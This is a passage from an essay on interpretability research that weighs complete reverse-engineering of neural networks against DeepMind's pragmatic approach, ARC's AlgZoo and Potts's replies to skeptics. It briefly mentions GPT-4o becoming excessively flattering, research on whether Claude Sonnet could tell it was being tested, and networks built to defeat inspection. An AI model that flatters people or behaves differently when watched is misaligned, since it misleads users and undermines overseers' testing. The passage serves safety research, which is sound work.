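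The comparison with computers is a weaker reason for optimism than it sounds. Anyone who can multiply and add could work through a language model's calculation by hand, but with 8 billion weights and one multiplication per second, a single token would take about 250 years. They would then have the model's answer but wouldn't know why it was right. The claim that people could understand a network "with enough time" therefore means little unless there is also a limit on how long the explanation can be.

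Experiments haven't settled the matter. What the grandmasters learned counts against the idea that everything useful in a network is alien, but researchers can't tell whether the parts they haven't explained are alien or merely difficult. People can deliberately build networks that defeat efficient inspection, so this kind of optimism can only apply to networks produced by ordinary training.

How short an explanation can be depends largely on how exact it must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a saying called Dmitry's Koan, that there is no such thing as interpreting a neural network, "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". An explanation at maximum precision would have to include a lot of noise. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes a similar point about theories of training, comparing a theory that describes everything to a map as large as the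 world. The results on compact proofs fit this view, since the short explanation was enough for understanding the method but not for guaranteeing 99.9% accuracy.

### Complete explanations or useful ones?

Researchers disagree about whether complete explanations are worth pursuing. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now tries to solve specific problems in making advanced AI safe, and judges its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. The team called on other researchers who share its goals to do the same.

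The Google DeepMind team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering or probing, and developing something more complicated only if these fail. The team still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but suggests setting a time limit and then confirming the results on a proxy task.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had been moving in this direction for some time. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises his view as the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead". In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic's research on whether its Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested. Simple steering had worked better than complex methods. If a researcher can change the relevant behaviour by adding one vector, a complete account of the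 network may not be worth the effort.

Critics answer that nobody can tell in advance which knowledge will be useful. In a reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had needed to predict the benefits of their theories before developing them, and had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. This is a reasonable defence of curiosity, but its examples were chosen with hindsight, so they don't show that complete reverse-engineering will succeed too.

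*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* accepts that the new approach is appealing, given the slow progress of the old one and the urgency of safety, but calls it "quietly broken". It objects to using tools designed for understanding, such as probes and SAEs, while judging them by their effect on a chosen measure. SAEs with partly random features score well, which gives this worry some support. Barez and colleagues list how faithfully proxies reflect the real goal as one of the field's open problems. A pragmatic researcher could reply that a method which reliably prevents harm is valuable even if nobody knows why it works. But it is hard to know whether the method will stay reliable in situations the proxy task didn't cover.

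The Alignment Research Center released AlgZoo in response to this debate. It agrees that complete understanding is far off, but thinks this is in part because researchers have spent too much effort partly understanding enormous models and too little fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Google DeepMind's team could draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, since researchers who can't fully explain 432 weights are unlikely to explain billions in time to be useful. The disagreement depends on whether methods developed on tiny networks will work on large ones. The Center hopes they will once a program can do most of the analysis. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers are working on this. In *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director calls the search for such explanations an "ambitious bet" and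 expects the organisation to grow.

Potts (2025), in the discussion paper *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, addresses the objection that faithful explanations become more complicated as networks do, until they are useless to people. He replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up trying to understand. He grants that current methods may not be enough.

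This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because complete access to a network doesn't make its explanation short. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* identifies complexity, not a lack of information, as the main difficulty in explaining how networks learn. The comparison with biology is a better argument for partial explanations, because biologists have learned a great deal about cells without a complete account of any of them.

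Another objection is that analysis is a luxury because engineers can improve AI by trial and error. Potts thinks anyone who holds this view should still hope that someone else is developing theories, just as engineers who design tall buildings need a model of the wind. He also points out that discovering the "A B … A" mechanism described earlier helped researchers design better state-space models, in response to the claim that interpretability has not improved AI. He counts informal studies of how networks behave as interpretability too. Those studies make the field's record look better, but they are weaker support for the search for complete explanations.

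Potts is least satisfied with interpretability's record on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the model's later training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for the problem or used one to fix it. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.
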